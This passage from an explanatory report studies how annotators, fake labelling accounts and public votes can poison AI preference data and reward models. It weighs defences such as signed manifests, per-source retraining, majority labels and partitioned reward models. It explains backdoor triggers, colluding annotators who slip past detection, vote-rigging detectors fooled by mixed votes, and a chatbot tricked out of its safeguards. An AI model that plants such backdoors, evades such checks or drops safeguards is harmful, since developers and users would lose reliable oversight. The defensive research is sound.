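Hired annotators are the most direct route. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could sign up through a crowd-work site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, or get hired through an outsourcing company such as Sama. One annotator can poison a larger share of the labels when fewer people share the work. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a team of "over 70" crowdworkers who produced 361,903 comparisons for harmlessness and as many for helpfulness. If 70 people shared the work equally, each supplied about 5,200 harmlessness comparisons, and any four could have poisoned 5.7% of the total. If the work was divided unevenly, the four busiest could have poisoned more.

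The design of that project limited what a hostile annotator could do. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, and the rankings then had to place every safe response above every unsafe one. To reverse such a pair, an annotator had to flag the safety mark as wrong, and the research team checked flagged cases. These safeguards didn't cover pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses. Two annotators agreed about harmlessness only 61% of the time, so a dissenting label wouldn't have stood out.

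Each annotator had more control in Anthropic's public dataset. Rando and Tramèr note that a single person chose the prompt and ranked the two responses, which is all their backdoor requires.

Labelling projects are often much larger now. Some projects for OpenAI include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). One person among ten thousand has little influence on the average label, but a specialised subject may still have only a few qualified annotators.

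Chatbot users supply labels too, since companies collect their upvotes and downvotes and periodically retrain on them. Other labels come from people who never deal with an AI company. Baumgärtner and colleagues explain that the Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its labels from Reddit votes, so anyone with a Reddit account could have influenced it. They also point out that developers often use public datasets to save money, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the files.

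### Sabotage, fraud and demonstrations

Cox reports that an anonymous contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing the worst response to sabotage the training. The article doesn't name the companies, and there is no evidence that any model changed. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating responses, and was probably right. If one of 200 equally busy annotators always picks the less popular response, an 80% preference falls to 79.6%. The same person could do far more damage by giving false labels only on comparisons involving one target, and would be harder to catch.

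The best-known attack through user input came in 2016, when Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce racist and offensive messages. The attack didn't involve preference labels.

Other documented cases involve people who wanted money. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts at Outlier, a labelling company owned by Scale AI. Pay depends on the country, so people in low-wage countries buy or rent European and American accounts and hide their location with residential proxies, which route their traffic through a home internet address. One worker in Kenya offered to do the labelling on someone else's account for a share of the pay. A dealer claimed to set up ten false accounts a day. Some sellers were frauds, and the reporters paid 100 dollars for an account they never received. None of these people seems to have wanted to poison a model,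 but an attacker could use the same market, and the developer's records would then list the wrong person.

Records can also be wrong about whether a person made the judgment. Cox found that companies had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI to do their work. If three annotators let the same chatbot choose the better response, the developer will record one chatbot's opinion as three people's judgments.

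Harmful feedback doesn't always indicate an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user tricked a chatbot into dropping its safeguards and then reacted positively to the answers. The user may simply have liked the answers, but a developer who trained on that feedback would reward the chatbot for dropping its safeguards.

Researchers have shown that some of these routes work. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a test in October 2024 in which researchers used a program to send 100 queries to Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, and got past both of its bot checks. They cast only tie votes to avoid contaminating the data. In a separate simulation on 55,000 recorded votes, hostile votes on 10% of the data changed the rankings substantially.

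Hillel and colleagues used the coin-flip prompts described earlier to test how much a user could change a model's answers with prompts and votes alone. With 200 hostile examples among 2,000, the model chose the false answer in 65% of multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, up from 5%. With 100 hostile examples of false financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, but it had already done so 34% of the time before the attack.

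The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts rarely appeared even when 40% of 5,000 examples were hostile, and they appeared in only 16% of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of solutions with the standard 200 hostile examples. The researchers suggest that it is easier for feedback to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact, which agrees with the results on policy training.

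No public report appears to document an attacker using preference labels to plant a targeted error in a deployed model. Such an attack would be hard to notice, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Signed records

Some attackers change labels after honest people have supplied them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a system that reveals such changes. It relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from a file. Changing even one label in the file produces a different string.

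1. The creator of a dataset computes a hash of the data and labels, either for the whole file or for each of many smaller chunks.
2. The creator puts the hashes in a manifest, a separate record that also identifies the dataset and points to the manifests of any data it came from.
3. The creator signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate authority vouches for the key's owner, as it does for secure websites.
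4. The creator can publish the manifest, or just its hash, in a distributed ledger. The ledger preserves the order of publication, so nobody can pass off a later version as the original.
5. Before training, the developer verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
6. After training, the developer signs the model too, with pointers to the data and software that went into it.

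Suppose someone breaks into the storage system and flips twelve labels in the supplement dataset. A single hash of the file would show that it had changed, but not where. With one hash for every 100 comparisons, the developer could narrow the search to at most twelve chunks, or 1,200 comparisons, and restore them from a backup.

If the annotators supplied the twelve false labels, every check would still succeed. The hashes prove only that the labels are the ones the creator signed, not that anybody meant them. VAMP also records only the creator's signature. A developer could also have each annotator's account sign every comparison when it is made, along with the exact responses shown on the screen. The annotator then couldn't deny the label, and nobody could swap the responses afterwards. But the signature would identify only an account, and AlgorithmWatch shows how easily accounts can change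 hands.

Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers and signing keys are secure. An employee who has the key, or who can alter the labels before the creator signs them, can get around the system. Signing would still help because, as Stokes and colleagues observe, public datasets seldom come with more than a weak hash on a website. A developer who downloads an altered copy of a preference dataset might therefore never find out.

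### Retraining without each source

A developer can also use provenance to test the sources. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group the data by source, such as a device or user account. For each group, they train one model with it and one without it, then compare their accuracy on trusted data. If the model without the group is more accurate, they remove the group permanently before testing the next.

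Testing all the labels from one source together makes the damage easier to see, because one false label rarely changes a model's accuracy but a few hundred might. It also takes less work, since a developer with 70 annotators needs about 70 extra training runs, compared with hundreds of thousands to test every comparison separately.

They tested the method on classifiers, using simulated devices. Each hostile device sent only poisoned data. The table compares the method with an earlier one that tests data points individually. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

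| Data points per device | Hostile devices | No defence | Testing single points | Testing whole devices | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

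Testing whole devices was clearly better when 30% of them were hostile. With 50 points per device and 10% of devices hostile, it was worse than no defence, because wrongly removing an honest device throws away a lot of good data. The method also needs enough trusted examples. In one experiment, it did not help with fewer than 120 and came close to perfect removal with 280.

Baracaldo and colleagues designed the method for an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. It misses a backdoor unless the trusted data contain the trigger, because the planted error doesn't affect comparisons without the trigger.

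Rando and Tramèr trained a 7B reward model on data that included 212 poisoned comparisons. It was 74.5% accurate on ordinary comparisons, compared with 73.1% without the poison. The difference may be due to chance, but if a single hostile annotator had supplied all 212, the higher accuracy would count under the method as a reason to keep that annotator.

Adding a few examples with the trigger to the trusted data might not be enough either. Removing the poison would raise accuracy on triggered comparisons from 42.5% to 73.3%. But if the trusted data had 100 triggered comparisons and 2,200 ordinary ones, the model would get about 31 more of the triggered ones right and about 31 more of the ordinary ones wrong, so overall accuracy would stay the same. The developer would have to measure accuracy on the triggered examples separately, which requires knowing the trigger.

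Attackers can also escape by working together. Suppose three annotators each supply four of the twelve false labels about the supplement, and the trusted data do include honest comparisons about it. Removing one of the three leaves 12 labels for the supplement and 4 against. The model still gets those trusted comparisons wrong, so its accuracy doesn't improve and the annotator stays. The same happens when either of the other two is removed instead. Measuring loss instead of accuracy would help, because removing one annotator lowers the loss on each trusted comparison from 1.61 to 1.39. Baracaldo and colleagues leave colluding sources to future work.

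They also describe a version for developers who have no trusted data. It splits every source's data between training and evaluation, and when it tests a source, it removes that source from both halves. Otherwise, a model that learned the error would score higher on the hostile data in the evaluation half. In their small example, removing the poison only from training lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, while removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%. Colluding annotators could defeat this version too, because their labels in the evaluation data would support one another's errors.

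### Several labels for each comparison

Developers can limit any one person's influence without judging anyone's honesty. The simplest way is to have several people label each comparison and take the majority. Three crowdworkers rated the safety of each response from Google's LaMDA chatbot (*LaMDA*, 2022).

Suppose 5% of the annotators are hostile and the developer assigns them at random. With three labels per comparison, hostile annotators hold a majority when at least two of the three are hostile:

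$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725$$

That is 0.73% of comparisons. With five labels, they need three, and the figure falls to 0.12%.

These figures assume that all honest annotators agree. When they don't, a hostile annotator on a panel of three needs only one honest annotator to vote the same way. The table shows how often the less popular response wins when there are no hostile annotators and when 5% of annotators are hostile and always vote for it.

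| Honest annotators who prefer the less popular response | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% and 5.0% | 0% and 0.73% | 0% and 0.12% |
| 10% | 10% and 14.5% | 2.8% and 5.7% | 0.9% and 2.4% |
| 20% | 20% and 24.0% | 10.4% and 14.5% | 5.8% and 9.3% |
| 40% | 40% and 43.0% | 35.2% and 39.6% | 31.7% and 37.0% |

When a fifth of honest annotators prefer the less popular response, the attack adds about 4 percentage points with either one label or three. When two fifths do, it adds more with three or five labels than with one, because a few labels can easily change a close result. Majority voting therefore removes a lot of the noise from honest annotators but offers little protection against an attacker who targets questions on which people disagree.

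Random assignment gives more protection. In the supplement example, if 5% of annotators were hostile and tasks were assigned at random, the expected number of labels favouring the supplement would rise from 4 to 4.8 out of 20 with one label per comparison, and from 2.1 to 2.9 with majority votes of three. The attacker needs 11. But if annotators can choose their tasks, hostile accounts can take all three places on the comparisons they are targeting, and voting then gives no protection.

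Having other annotators label the same responses is most useful when annotators write their own prompts. Rando and Tramèr's attacker could still insert a trigger, but two honest colleagues would usually outvote the reversed label on a clearly harmful response. Extra labels wouldn't stop an attack like BADREWARD, in which honest labels cause the damage.

### Separate models for separate people

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes another structural defence, this one with a provable guarantee. It divides the training data into groups that don't overlap, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so a poisoned example can affect only one vote. The method certified at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 added examples on images of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs.

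*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes how the method uses a hash function to assign each labelled example to a group. This doesn't suit preference data from hostile annotators, because the 5,200 comparisons from one person would be spread across all the groups. A developer could instead put all of each annotator's comparisons in a single group.

Suppose 50 groups each have their own reward model, and the models vote on which of two responses is better. Four hostile annotators can control at most four models. Each model that switches its vote reduces the lead by two, so the four annotators can reduce it by at most eight. A vote of 30 to 20 could become 26 to 24, with the same winner, but a vote of 29 to 21 could become a tie.

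The proof holds however many labels the four people supply, and even if they cooperate. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data. But the proof requires that no hostile material gets into the other groups. If annotators write prompts for one another to judge, or if all 50 models start from a poisoned reward model, the four people can influence more than four votes.

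Levine and Feizi also have a version for flipped labels, in which every model can train on all the unlabelled examples but only on its own group's labels. For preference data, the models could share the prompts and responses, as long as the attacker can't write them.

Disagreement weakens this defence too. If each honest model has an 80% chance of voting for the more popular response, the lead will almost always exceed eight, but if the chance is 60%, it will exceed eight only 56% of the time. With 361,903 comparisons, each model would also train on only about 7,200, from one or two people, and would learn those people's tastes.

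The vote is least reliable on rare questions. The 20 supplement comparisons could reach at most 20 of the 50 models. If 16 of those models voted against the supplement and four voted for it, the lead would be 12, which is safe. But the other 30 models would vote based on unrelated features, and their votes would typically shift the lead by five or six in either direction.

Training 50 models, each on a fiftieth of the data, need not take much more computation than training one model on all of it, but scoring a response takes 50 times as much. The proof also covers only one choice between two responses at a time. Policy training involves a huge number of such choices, and in some of them the lead will be narrow enough that four annotators could overturn it.

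### Fake accounts, limits and privacy

All these calculations treat each account as a different person. One labour broker told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If 40 such accounts joined 70 honest annotators, they would hold a majority on 30% of comparisons with three labels each. If the developer assigned accounts to the 50 models at random, the 40 accounts would reach about 28 models, enough to win any vote among them all.

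Limiting how many comparisons each account can label forces an attacker to use more accounts. With a limit of 500, supplying 5.7% of the harmlessness data in BeaverTails would take 42 accounts instead of four, but the developer would also need to recruit and check more than 700 annotators instead of 70. For public voting sites, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends setting limits high enough not to obstruct ordinary users and looking for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern.

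A careful attacker can imitate the usual pattern. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), mixing in about 20% normal votes cut a detector's accuracy to 20% and weakened the attack by less than 15%. Someone who gives a few false labels among thousands of honest ones would be even harder to find.

Broad sabotage is easier to detect if annotators label some of the same comparisons. When opinion is split 80–20, two honest annotators agree 68% of the time. An honest annotator agrees 50% of the time with someone who answers at random, and 20% of the time with someone who always picks the worse response. A hundred shared comparisons would usually be enough to reveal either.

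Stronger identity checks intrude on workers' privacy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), profiles a writer who joined Mercor, a company that sells training data. After an interview with an AI, she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Most of the workers interviewed for the article used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

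Some defences need less information than this. A developer can group labels by source using only a stable code for each annotator, and the labelling company can keep the names. But the developer then has to trust that company to make sure nobody has more than one code. A public ledger should contain hashes rather than personal details, because nobody can delete its entries. Even a stable code means keeping a long-term record of what each person asked and liked when the votes come from ordinary users.

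### Official guidance and disclosure

Official guidance concentrates on tampering after collection. In May 2025, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track where their data come from, verify them with hashes, sign changes and keep a history that nobody can rewrite. These measures resemble VAMP and, like it, don't reveal whether an authenticated annotator lied. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the type and provenance of their training data. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

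Published research sometimes describes the annotators in detail. Ji and colleagues report their approximate number, their education and how often they agreed, and the LaMDA paper gives the crowdworkers' demographics. Companies reveal much less about their commercial labelling. The writer whom 凤凰网 profiles never learned whose model she was training, because managers spoke only of "the client". An investigation by the research group SOMO, reported by Tech Policy Press, found 18 suppliers of data work for Amazon alone. Appen, a supplier to most of the large technology companies in the study, did not answer questions about its projects' clients, purpose or data privacy.

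Even with a list of suppliers, an outsider would need to know how many people labelled the comparisons on a given subject, how evenly they shared the work, and whether they could choose their tasks to estimate the risk. The companies that make the leading chatbots don't normally publish this information, so outsiders can't apply the calculation about four people and 6% of the data to a current model.
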